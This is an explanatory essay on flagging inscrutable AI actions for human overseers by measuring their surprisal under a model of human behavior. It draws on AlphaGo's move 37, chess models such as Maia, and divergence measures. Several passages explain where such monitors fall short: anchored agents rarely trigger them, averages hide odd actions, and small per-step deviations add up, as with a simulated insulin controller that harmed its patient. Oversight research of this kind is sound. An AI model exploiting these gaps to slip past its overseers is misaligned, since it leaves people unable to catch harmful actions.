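# Distance from a model of human behavior as an alarm for inscrutable AI actions

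## What would the alarm do, and what has to be true for it to work?

An AI agent that plays games, drives a car or writes software takes more actions than the people responsible for it can examine. An alarm could pick out the actions worth examining by using a *human model*, which is trained on records of human decisions and estimates how likely a person would be to choose each possible action. When the agent picks an action to which the human model gives a very low probability, the alarm sends it to an *overseer*, the person or group who must judge whether the action is acceptable. The idea relies on a guess that improbable actions will often be *inscrutable*, meaning that the overseer cannot work out their purpose or merit with the time and information available.

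The most famous improbable action by an AI agent is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Google reported after the match that, on its data, a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Snell (2016), in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, quoted Wired's report that the commentators "couldn’t even begin to evaluate the merits of the move", and Fan Hui, the European champion, who said "It’s not a human move." Fan Hui also said, in an explanation that Google Arts & Culture reproduces, that the move went against all conventional teaching. It nevertheless helped AlphaGo win the game, according to Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*.

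Move 37 is the kind of move the alarm is meant to catch, and an alarm set at 1 in 10,000 would have held it back and shown it to a professional player. The player might well have had no idea at that moment whether to allow it.

### From a probability to a flag

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaGo its first policy by *imitation learning*, training a neural network to predict the moves in recorded games by human experts. Such a network is a human model. Google's *AlphaGo*, a post from January 2016, reports that the network trained on 30 million moves and correctly predicted 57 percent of human moves, against a previous record of 44 percent. The engineers then strengthened the program by *reinforcement learning*, which uses trial and error to make the actions that lead to reward more probable. The trials came from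 *self-play*, or games between versions of the program. Only winning counts in self-play, so nothing holds the program to human habits. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is the probability that the network trained on human games gave to the move the finished program chose, and it measures the resulting gap for that one move.

The alarm would check each action the agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The human model takes the same situation as input and returns the probability that a person would take that action. Software converts this probability to *surprisal*, which is minus its natural logarithm, measured in nats. An action that half of all people would take has a surprisal of 0.7 nats, a 1 in 100 action has 4.6, and move 37 has 9.2. If the surprisal is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. If it is above, the action waits until the overseer approves it, blocks it or asks for more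 information. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more odd actions but gives the overseer more to read.

Surprisal describes a single action, while a related quantity, *KL divergence*, describes a whole policy. KL divergence is the average, over the agent's own actions, of the log of the ratio between the agent's probability for an action and the human model's. Suppose a situation allows two actions, a usual one that people choose 99 percent of the time and an odd one that they choose 1 percent of the time, and the agent picks each half the time. The log ratio is ln(0.50/0.99), or −0.68, for the usual action and ln(0.50/0.01), or 3.91, for the odd one. The agent takes each equally often, so the KL divergence is the plain average, 1.61 nats. It is the same whichever action the agent ends up taking, but the surprisal is 0.01 nats for the usual action and 4.6 for the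 odd one. An alarm that has to stop the odd action and allow the usual one therefore needs surprisal or a similar measure of individual actions.

### Unexpected, unexplained, impossible to check

Surprisal measures only how unexpected an action is by the standard of human behavior. It does not measure whether the overseer can say what the action is for, or whether the overseer can independently check a reason someone offers for it, even a good one.

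Psychologists have shown that people's surprise at an event depends on how well they can explain it, as well as on how unlikely they think it is. In *Making Sense of Surprise*, Maguire, Maguire and Keane told some students that it rains one day a week and others that high pressure was about to bring clear, sunny days. Both groups thought rain the next day about equally unlikely, at 15 and 16 percent. But when asked how surprising rain would be on a 7-point scale, the students told about the weekly rain gave it 2.6, and those given the sunny forecast gave it 5.2. Rain fits "one day a week" without further explanation, but it doesn't fit the forecast. In a later experiment, people who read about an unexpected event together with its cause (the alarm clock failed to ring because its batteries had run out) reported less surprise than people who read about the event alone, 3.97 against 5.01. People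 who had to invent a cause reported 4.84. An overseer guessing at an agent's reasons is in much the same position as this last group.

Foster and Keane, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, ran eight experiments and found that the difficulty of explaining an outcome best predicted how surprising people found it. The experiments used short scenarios, not software decisions, so they support the distinction between improbable and surprising outcomes better than they support any particular number. The philosophical paper *What Makes Something Surprising?* illustrates this distinction with its own abstract, which has exactly 190 words, a number no reader expected but none finds surprising. Such cases will be common for a model of human behavior wherever a choice has many options. For example, almost any exact wording of an email is improbable, though few emails are puzzling.

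At the match in Seoul, some observers understood move 37 sooner than others. The commentators were at a loss, but Fan Hui, who had spent months advising the AlphaGo team, said it took him about ten seconds to see how the stone connected with the others. It was harder to check human judgments of the game. The blog post *stonefight at the goke corral* (2016), written the day after the game, noted that AlphaGo's own evaluation had reportedly shown a steady advantage, and asked who besides AlphaGo could verify the human commentators' opinions. The same difficulty arose in the fifth game. In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's log of the match, Hassabis (2016) described an early AlphaGo move that looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea, and did not settle which.

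### Three links

For a high surprisal to be a useful warning, three things have to be true:

1. The human model's probabilities match what people do.
2. The actions that people rarely take are the ones that overseers fail to understand.
3. The flags are few enough, and right often enough, for overseers to act on them.

AlphaGo's 57 percent is only partial evidence that its probabilities were right, because it measures how often the network's top guess was the human move. The alarm depends on the probabilities given to very unlikely moves, and checking a claim of "1 in 10,000" takes tens of thousands of comparable cases. Three days after move 37, a human played a move that Google also put at 1 in 10,000, Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won.

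One such move does not show that the estimate was wrong, because even a perfectly accurate human model would flag human players fairly often. At move 37 the board had roughly 325 open points. If nearly all of them had a human probability of 1 in 10,000, a threshold at 9.2 nats could flag a human player on about 3 percent of moves. That is an upper limit, since many points on a Go board are far less likely than that. The rate of flags depends on how many improbable actions are available as well as on how improbable each one is.

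Move 78 also fits poorly with the assumption that people fail to understand what they rarely do. It had the same surprisal as move 37, and the commentators in Hassabis's log called it brilliant. Much of the literature still starts from this assumption. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced Maia, a chess model trained on human games, begins from the premise that AI systems often approach problems differently from people and "thus may be uninterpretable". Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, cite earlier work for the claim that people find the moves of self-play agents hard to understand even when they can query the agent's analysis. Both papers measure how well models predict human moves, but neither measures how well people understand moves.

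What a person would do may also differ from what an overseer expects *this agent* to do. Research on robot planning has mostly used the overseer's expectations. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) describes an observer who holds several hypotheses about a robot (it is fetching coffee, it is delivering mail) plus a catch-all hypothesis that its workings are unknown. The catch-all assigns the same small likelihood to every possible behavior. The observer watches the robot and updates by Bayes' rule. The behavior is *explicable* to the degree that probability remains on the hypotheses other than the catch-all.

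Move 37 illustrates the rough sizes involved, if the human model stands in for the observer's hypotheses. The catch-all would give each open point about 1 chance in 325, which is 31 times the human model's 1 in 10,000. An observer who began with 1 percent on the catch-all would end with about 24 percent, which is real doubt but well short of bafflement. The substitution is questionable, though, because an overseer who has watched AlphaGo for months no longer expects it to play like a person. They may find its inhuman habits ordinary, and may be puzzled by a human-looking move that is out of character.

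Evidence from medicine about the workload is encouraging. The review *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era* summarizes a study by Segal and colleagues of a system that flags medication orders that are statistical outliers. The alerts were clinically useful, placed a low burden on staff, included few false positives and led to changes in later orders. But human prescribers wrote the orders, and checking an unusual dose is much easier than checking an AI's unusual plan.

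### An alarm and a penalty

Engineers can also build the distance into an agent's training or planning, as Jacob and colleagues do for the strategy game Diplomacy. Their agent maximizes its reward minus lambda times the KL divergence between its policy and an *anchor*, which is a human model. A larger lambda keeps this *anchored agent* closer to human play and gives reward less influence. The penalty discourages odd actions but does not forbid them. In the two-action example above, the agent would choose the odd action as often as the usual one only if the odd action's reward were higher by about 4.6 times lambda.

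An alarm takes the overseer's time but leaves the agent's policy unchanged, so AlphaGo could still play move 37 if somebody approved it. A penalty for departing from the human model takes none of the overseer's time, but a strong one would probably have kept AlphaGo from playing the move at all. The reasons for using them also differ. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow the local human convention rather than its own solution. That argument holds whether or not an overseer is watching, so evidence that anchored agents play well, or play like people, does not show that high surprisal identifies the actions an overseer will misjudge. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes agents that stay intelligible either by conforming to people's expectations or by changing those expectations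 through explanation. An alarm leaves room for an explanation because it pauses the action when one would help.

Training an agent to stay close to the anchor can also make distance from the anchor less useful as an alarm. Such an agent will seldom trigger the alarm, so the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

A direct test would score an agent's actions with a model of human behavior and ask overseers to judge the same actions. It would then measure whether the scores predict the overseers' failures and whether the alarm's flags improve their decisions. No published study appears to have done this. The existing evidence comes from tests of individual conditions the alarm depends on, most of which were run for other purposes.

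Detectors for faulty language-model agents already exist, but they do not compare an agent's steps with human choices. *TrajAD* (2026) trains its detector on correct runs and deliberately damaged copies. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) flags plans that do not suit the task or are malformed, and reports F1 scores (a combined measure of missed faults and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.88 to 0.94 on test sets with equal numbers of good and bad plans. Neither detector estimates whether a person would have taken the step, or whether an overseer could follow it. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) comes closer to testing understanding, by having participants watch a sequence of an AI player's actions and try to infer its goal. It aims to design policies that people can read, and does not include an alarm.

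The closest thing to a test of the chain is a study of which chess moves people admire. In *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) collected moves annotated by Lichess users, 820 of them as brilliant, 1,637 as good and 4,518 with other non-negative comments. They analyzed each move at five search depths with both Maia, which plays like a decent club player, and Leela Chess Zero, a very strong engine trained by self-play. A small neural network trained on these analyses separated brilliant moves from the rest with 79 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. When they replaced Maia's estimate of the winning chances after a move with the lowest possible value, the network's brilliance score rose by 0.026 on average. People do seem to prize good moves that a human-like player would underrate. However, the effect is small, and the system also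 used that lowest value for moves the search had never reached, which makes the result harder to interpret. Maia's winning chances alone gave only 58 percent accuracy. Annotators who call a move brilliant have also usually understood its point, which is nearly the opposite of finding it inscrutable.

The same numbers show how much the third link depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the target is among all the cases examined. The classifier catches 71 percent of brilliant moves and wrongly flags 15 percent of the others. When half the moves are brilliant, 83 percent of its flags are correct. Among the annotated moves, where about 12 percent are brilliant, about 39 percent of its flags would be correct. If one move in a hundred were brilliant, about 5 percent would be correct, and a reader would have to check about twenty flagged moves to find a brilliant one.

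## How well can a model predict what people will choose?

Chess offers the best evidence on this question. People played more than a billion games online in 2019, and the sites record every move, along with the players' clocks and their ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. On Lichess, the free site that supplies most of the research data, the average rating in 2020 was about 1500, and a tenth of players were rated above 2000.

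Maia-3 is the most accurate of the well-known models of human chess play. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026, *Chessformer*) trained it on Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025. Each training example pairs a position from one of these games with the move the player made. The network takes as input the current position, the seven previous positions and both players' ratings. It scores every combination of a starting square and a destination square, then converts the scores of the legal moves into probabilities. After each batch of examples, the training software adjusts the network to make the moves people played slightly more probable.

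This kind of training usually minimizes the average surprisal of the human moves, which is the same quantity the alarm would use. The smallest Maia-3 model reached an average of 1.39. If that figure is in nats, as is standard, a typical human move has about the same surprisal as a 1 in 4 event. Move 37's surprisal, 9.2 nats, is much higher.

### From weakened engines to Maia-3

Before there were models of human play, chess sites produced human-like opponents by weakening a strong program, usually by limiting how many moves ahead it could search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* tested whether this makes a program play like a person. Fifteen weakened versions of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, chose the human's move only 33 to 41 percent of the time, and even the weakest versions matched strong players better than weak ones. Leela Chess Zero, another engine, reached 46 percent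 at best. Its accuracy barely depended on the players' skill, and one version matched 40 percent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Weak engines play badly in a different way from weak people, so an engine's preferences are a poor substitute for a human model.

The first Maia used the same type of network as Leela but was trained on human games instead of self-play. It consisted of nine models, each trained on 12 million games from one 100-point band of ratings. Each model was most accurate on players rated close to its own band, and these peak accuracies ranged from about 51 to 53 percent. Adding a tree search to look ahead made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, although Jacob and colleagues later found a form of search that helps slightly.

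*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine models with a single one that takes the players' skill levels as an input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which works like a language model. It reads the game as a sequence of moves and predicts the next one. Monroe and colleagues compared all of these on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes:

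| Model | Human moves matched |
| --- | --- |
| Maia (2020), version nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, scored 53.7 percent, higher than Maia-2. The test leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which a model could memorize, and all moves after a player's clock first drops below 30 seconds.

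That last exclusion matters. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained a model of similar design and size that takes the players' remaining time and recent pace as additional inputs. On games from May 2026, filtered in the same way, it beat Maia-3 by only 57.9 percent to 57.5. With every position included, the lead grew to 1.3 points, and it was almost 5 points when players had less than a twentieth of their starting time left. When they gave the model clock readings from other positions, nearly all of the 5-point lead disappeared.

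### Why 57 percent is not a 43 percent error rate

Suppose that 60 percent of players in a given chess position take a pawn and 40 percent retreat a bishop. A perfect model would give exactly those probabilities, but its top guess would still be wrong for 40 percent of players. Accuracy is therefore limited by how much people's choices differ from each other's and from their own on another day.

An incidental result in *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) suggests that the ceiling on prediction accuracy is low, at least in some chess positions. ChessMimic is a set of small models of human players, one for each rating band. Johnson left very common positions out of the training data and instead stored a record of what people had played in them. For each position, the record held more than a thousand decisions by players who had reached it through the same last twelve moves. When these positions came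 up in new games, the most popular recorded move matched the player's choice only 52.4 percent of the time. The network, which had not trained on them, scored 53.0 percent. These positions were mostly from openings and endgames, where several moves may be equally good, so the ceiling could well be higher elsewhere.

Accuracy also depends on how strong the players are. Johnson ran the largest Maia-3 model on 4.8 million positions from April 2026 and found that it matched 51 percent of moves by players rated below 1000 and 62 percent of moves by players rated above 2200. Monroe and colleagues attribute this gap to two sources of error. Weak players' moves are simple to model but erratic, and accuracy on them seems to level off at around 50 percent however large the network is. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves takes more chess knowledge, so larger networks keep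 improving. Like Monroe and colleagues, I expect most future gains in accuracy to come from the top of the rating range.

A model's top five guesses give a better idea of what it has learned than its top guess alone. The person's move was among ChessMimic's five most probable moves 91 percent of the time, and *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports the same figure for a different small model on slower games. An alarm that flagged every move outside the top five would therefore go off on about 9 percent of ordinary human moves.

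### The probabilities that matter are the small ones

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, people should play about one in a hundred of the moves to which it gives a 1 percent probability. The alarm depends on the model being calibrated for very improbable moves.

Two models that agree on the most likely move in every position have the same accuracy, but they can give an odd move very different probabilities. If one model gives the move its true probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other gives it 1 in 100,000, its surprisal is 6.9 nats under the first and 11.5 under the second. An alarm set at move 37's level of 9.2 nats would therefore stop the move only under the second model.

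Training does little to correct such a mistake. The second model's average surprisal in that position is only about 0.004 nats higher, compared with a typical total of 1.39. ChessMimic's training instead uses the Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities, and the same mistake raises that score by at most about two millionths. Both scores are best when every probability is exactly right, so neither rewards making small probabilities too high or too low.

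Several papers report calibration, but not for the low move probabilities an alarm would rely on. Johnson checks forecasts of who will win. In the tenth of positions where ChessMimic predicted the lowest scores for the player to move, its average prediction was 0.085 and the players' average score was 0.080. *Well-Calibrated Result Probabilities and Human Move Prediction for Elite Classical Chess* (2026) also reports calibration for results, but only accuracy for moves. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, "skill calibration" means how closely Allie's playing strength matches its opponent's rating (it was off by 49 points on average). *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) plots predicted probability against how often the prediction came true, but only for each model's top move.

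There is some reason to doubt the model's low probabilities. Kumar S writes that Otter, like all earlier human chess models, systematically underpredicts blunders (serious mistakes). Kumar S gives no measurement, but attributes the problem to blunders being rare and so counting for little in training. That explains why a blunder is seldom the model's top guess, but not by itself why its probability would be too low, since a model can correctly give a rare event a small probability.

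Dziwniel and Lu measured how much a chess model underestimates human blunders and found a more convincing cause, which is that the model lacks information about the clock. They took positions in which players were short of time, sampled moves from each model's probabilities, and used Stockfish to judge them. In the most severe time trouble, people blundered on 11.6 percent of moves. A model trained without clock information blundered on 9.5 percent, and the same design trained with it blundered on 11.4 percent. When they set the second model's clock input to show plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0 percent on the same positions. An alarm built on the model without clock information would therefore overestimate how strange hurried human mistakes are.

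This is the closest thing to a tail test in the chess work, and the result is encouraging for blunders as a group. It is weaker evidence about any particular move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, because overestimates for some blunders can cancel underestimates for others.

No chess model appears to have come with a test of the probabilities it gives to very unlikely moves, though such a test would be easy to run. Johnson's 4.8 million positions contain roughly 95 million legal moves, at a low estimate of 20 per position. If a tenth of those had a predicted probability near 1 in 10,000, and the predictions were right, people should have played about 950 of them. Counting how many they did play would show whether those predictions were off by as little as 10 percent.

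### Which human?

How likely a person is to choose an action depends on the person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* reports that the Maia chess models trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 picked the same move in only 65 percent of positions. The differences are larger for tactics that take some experience to spot, such as the *intermezzo*, an unexpected move played before an obvious recapture. On Lichess puzzles that require one, Johnson found that a ChessMimic model of weak players chose the correct move 30 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the model of players above 2200. An alarm based on beginners would tend to flag good intermezzos, many of which an alarm based on experts would not flag.

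The strongest human players play more like engines than weaker players do. For classical games between players rated at least 2400, *Well-Calibrated Result Probabilities* reports that the engine's best move matched the human move 55.5 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for a model of human play. In the original Maia tests, Stockfish matched at most 41 percent of human moves. The games and engine settings differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but an agent that plays like an engine would probably stand out much less among grandmasters than among club players.

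The comparison must also specify how much time the reference person has. When the time left changes from two minutes to one second, ChessMimic's probability for the move it rates most likely falls from 0.55 on average to 0.47, and worse moves become more likely. For oversight, a person with time to think seems the better standard, even though an AI agent may decide in a fraction of a second, because comparing it with a person who has one second left would make careless actions look normal.

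Engineers could go further and model one individual. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* started from a Maia model and continued training on a single player's games. For players with 40,000 recorded games, accuracy at predicting their moves rose from 54.4 percent with the Maia model nearest their rating to 59.3 percent with the individual model. Few people have that many recorded decisions of any kind. Tang et al. (2026), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, cut the number of games needed from 5,000 to 20 by starting from models of similar players, which makes a model of a particular overseer at least conceivable.

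It is less clear how much of a person such models capture. Sogliuzzo, who modeled 14 elite players, objects that the field relies on top-guess accuracy, which ignores the natural variety in how people play. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) instead modeled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, without using any of their games against each other, and then had the models play each other. Hanna compared the openings in these simulated games with those in the real games under all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight names to the models. With one of the methods, the correct assignment gave the closest match. The same method did little to make the wins, draws and losses more realistic. It captured the players' opening habits, which is useful, but predicting what would surprise each player would take much more.

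### The baseline moves

Human habits change, and a model of human behavior describes the period its data came from. In online blitz chess, habits seem to change slowly. Maia-3 matched 57.3 percent of moves when Johnson tested it on games from 2022, and 57.5 percent when Dziwniel and Lu tested it on games from May 2026 with similar filters.

Professional Go changed much faster, probably because of AI. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to judge their quality. After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals' decisions improved markedly. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became more strongly associated with good decisions.

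A human model trained on Go records from before 2016 would therefore give too little probability to some moves that professionals now play. Retraining it on recent games would fix that, and would also lower the surprisal of an AI agent's moves even though the agent hadn't changed, so the alarm would give fewer warnings. That is appropriate if professionals now understand the moves, but not if they have only memorized what the programs play, because the moves are then as inscrutable as before.

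### Beyond games

Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, a model meant to predict human choices in general, and presented it in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*. They further trained a large language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants. Centaur was better than existing cognitive models at predicting the choices of participants who were not in its training data. It could also still predict choices when Binz and colleagues changed an experiment's cover story or structure, such as by adding a third option to a gambling task that had two.

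Critics doubt that Centaur is a model of human thinking. In *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) report that it recalled up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people recall about seven. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Liu and Ding replaced the task instructions with misleading ones and found that Centaur often still predicted the participants' original choices. This suggests that it relied partly on statistical patterns in the transcripts rather than on the task as described.

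It would not matter much for an alarm if Centaur reached correct predictions by an inhuman route. The memory result is more worrying because the prediction itself is wrong. An alarm built on a model that treats reciting 256 digits as normal would fail to flag a plainly superhuman performance. Centaur's good average score on new participants is also weak evidence about actions that one person in 10,000 would take, because many of the experiments offer only a handful of options, most of which people choose fairly often.

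## How is the distance from human behavior measured?

Suppose that a chess position offers four moves, and that the human model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.0999 and 0.0001. If P(a) is the human model's probability for an action a, then

surprisal(a) = −ln P(a)

The most popular move has a surprisal of 0.5 nats, and the least popular has 9.2 nats, the same as AlphaGo's move 37. The overseer needs only the human model and the action to compute surprisal, so the measure works even for an agent whose inner workings are secret.

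KL divergence compares whole policies, so it also needs Q(a), the agent's probability for each action. It has two directions, and in both of them Σ means adding up over all the available actions:

KL(agent‖human) = Σ Q(a) ln [Q(a) / P(a)]

KL(human‖agent) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

The agent-first direction, which most papers call "reverse", penalizes an agent for doing what people rarely do, while the human-first direction, which they call "forward", penalizes it for rarely doing what people often do. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses the same names and got better results with the reverse version when training language models on math problems.

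Two imaginary agents in the four-move position show how much the direction of the divergence matters. A predictable agent always plays the most popular move. An erratic agent plays like a person nine times out of ten and otherwise plays the move that people choose once in 10,000 times. An alarm should score the erratic agent higher, but the human-first divergence is only 0.10 nats for that agent and infinite for the predictable one, which never plays the other three moves that people choose a combined 40 percent of the time. The agent-first divergence is nearly the same for both, at 0.51 nats for the predictable agent and 0.60 for the erratic one. The erratic agent plays the rare move a thousand times as often as people do, but the logarithm reduces that factor to 6.9, and the average gives it a weight of only one tenth.

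Other averages give such extremes more weight. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the ratio Q(a)/P(a) itself and subtracts 1. It is 0.67 for the predictable agent and 100 for the erratic one. The essay *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of distances, the most extreme of which depends only on the largest ratio. Surprisal needs no such adjustment, because the odd move scores 9.2 nats whenever the erratic agent plays it.

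*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) shows that behavioral cloning, the kind of imitation learning that trains a model to predict recorded actions, uses the human-first direction. Other kinds use other distances. In the paper's example, drivers avoid a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. If the learner can only represent a single bell curve of steering angles, the human-first direction makes it cover both sides, so it often steers into the tree. The agent-first direction makes it pick one side. This problem matters more for continuous actions such as steering than for chess moves, because a chess network can score every legal move separately.

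### When the agent's policy is hidden

In chess, an overseer with access to the agent's probabilities can compute either divergence by adding up a few dozen terms. Without that access, the overseer would have to run the agent many times from the same situation and count its choices. If the agent always makes the same choice there, the agent-first divergence is the surprisal of that choice.

The divergence is harder to compute for text, because the sum has a term for every possible string of words. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that researchers usually sample some outputs and average the log ratios. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative, which the true divergence never is. In the earlier two-action example, where the true value is 1.61 nats, one sample of the usual action would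 give −0.68. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by computing the divergence exactly over every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step of the sampled text. Both methods need the probabilities from both models.

### Correcting for open positions

If a position has 40 equally likely moves, each has a surprisal of 3.7 nats, so an alarm set at 3 nats would flag all of them. In the four-move position, the same alarm would flag only the 1-in-10,000 move.

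One repair is to subtract the average surprisal of human play in the position, which is its *entropy*:

entropy = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

The entropy is 0.9 nats in the four-move position and 3.7 nats in the 40-move position. After the entropy is subtracted, the odd move still scores 8.3 and each of the 40 equally likely moves scores zero.

The best evidence that this correction helps comes from detectors of machine-written text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a machine-written passage would score higher than a human-written one, where guessing gives 0.50. When passages were scored with the language model that had produced the machine-written ones, the log-probability alone gave 0.87 and the entropy alone gave 0.50. Combining the two, and dividing by how much the log-probability typically varies, gave 0.99. *FIBER* (2026) still uses this score as its main signal.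 However, these detectors look for unusually low surprisal, because language models tend to choose more probable words than people do, while the alarm looks for unusually high surprisal.

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023), a paper from the self-driving car company Waymo, subtracts the surprisal of the most likely outcome instead. The researchers wanted the most expected outcome to score zero because people in an earlier experiment reported no surprise at it. Their measure also suits continuous quantities such as a car's position. Dividing the road into finer strips makes every strip less probable, so plain surprisal grows without limit, but their measure depends only on the ratio between two strips' probabilities, which converges.

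Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, propose a third option, which scores an observation by how often one at least as improbable would occur. For the alarm, that means how often a human would take an action at least as improbable as the AI's. The table compares all these scores. Its last row uses a hypothetical email that half of people archive, while the other half send one of 500 equally likely replies.

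| Action | Surprisal | Minus entropy | Minus top action's surprisal | Chance that a person does something at least as improbable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move with probability 0.60 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Move with probability 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Move with probability 0.0999 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| Move with probability 0.0001 | 9.2 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0.0001 |
| Any of 40 equal moves | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
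| One of 500 equal replies | 6.9 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 0.50 |

Both subtractions leave the email reply with a score above 3 nats, although half of people send a reply. Hyndman and Frazier's score handles this case correctly. It is also easy to interpret, because flagging every action that scores below 0.01 would flag 1 percent of human actions if the human model were accurate.

Estimated probabilities are least reliable when they are low, so Hyndman and Frazier suggest ranking each surprisal against the surprisals of recorded observations. This only requires the model to put improbable events in the right order. They advise having enough records that at least ten are expected to fall beyond the threshold. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would then need 100,000 recorded human actions, which are hard to collect in almost any domain except chess.

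All of these corrections make the alarm more lenient in open positions, where overseers may need the most help. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) measured a related entropy along the best line of play. This entropy is low when the moves are forced and high when several are viable. Most players below expert level struggled with the high-entropy lines.

### One step or forty

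Suppose an agent meets 40 positions like the four-move one, and plays the second most popular move 80 percent of the time and the third most popular 20 percent of the time. After subtracting the entropy, these moves score 0.3 and 1.4 nats, so neither would trigger an alarm set at 3 nats. But the average is about 0.5 nats per move, so the total over 40 moves is about 20. A human player's total would average zero and rarely exceed 7.

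KL divergence adds up in the same way. Ke and colleagues show that the agent-first divergence for a whole sequence of actions is the number of steps times the average divergence per step, where the average is over the situations the agent reaches. Forty steps at 0.5 nats each again total 20 nats.

Averages have the opposite weakness of hiding single odd actions. One 9.2-nat move among 39 typical human ones raises the average surprisal only from 0.9 to 1.1. Uncorrected totals are no use either, because they grow with the length of the game, and 40 ordinary human moves in such positions total about 36 nats. An overseer would do best to watch both the highest corrected score and the corrected total. However, a high total doesn't identify a particular move to inspect, so the overseer would have to judge the whole plan, which is a different task from judging one move.

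Very low totals are also unusual for humans. The predictable agent plays the most popular move 40 times in a row, which a person would do about once in 750 million attempts. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) gives a similar example with images, using a simple model in which a plain gray image is the most probable but random samples never look like it. An alarm for inscrutable actions can probably ignore low totals, because the overseer expected each of those moves.

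### Where the actions lead

Actions that look nearly normal can lead to very abnormal situations. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin controller whose reward prioritized saving money on insulin over the patient's health. At any given moment, it was only slightly more likely than a reference controller to give a little less insulin, but the patient's glucose typically ended up far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare the policies' *occupancy measures*, meaning the share of time each policy spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less.

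Laidlaw and colleagues use a simple case of the same kind in one of their proofs. Suppose that a person leaves a safe state on 1 percent of steps and an agent leaves it on 2 percent. The agent-first divergence is only 0.004 nats per step, and leaving has a surprisal of 4.6 nats whether the person or the agent does it. After 100 steps, however, the person has a 37 percent chance of still being safe and the agent only 13 percent. The proof uses this construction to show that no penalty from a very broad class of action-based distances, including KL divergence, can guarantee that the agent does at least as well as the reference policy.

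The total distance gives more protection than the average distance per step. Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between two policies' whole sequences of states and actions is at least as large as the divergence between the states and actions they visit on average. If the total is small, the agent can't have strayed far, but a small distance per step doesn't ensure this over a long run.

In the insulin simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues scored each controller on patient health, where higher is better. The reference controller scored −72,600. The best controller with a KL penalty on its actions scored −73,400, and the best with a χ² penalty on its states and actions scored −47,600. The penalties were applied during training, so these results only suggest that an alarm based on actions would miss the same failures.

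For a chatbot writing a single answer, the two kinds of KL divergence are equal, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens can produce it. They can differ when chance affects the outcome or when several routes lead to the same state. For example, an unusual order of chess moves can produce a familiar position, and an action-based alarm would flag the moves even though play is ordinary from then on. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, as many agents now do.

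State-based distance is also harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the agent's states from the reference policy's, which takes many runs. This method is practical for auditing an agent before release, but using it to score a single proposed action would require predicting where that action leads.

### Many wordings of one action

In language, several strings can express the same action, and its probability is split among them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability when a model answers a question.

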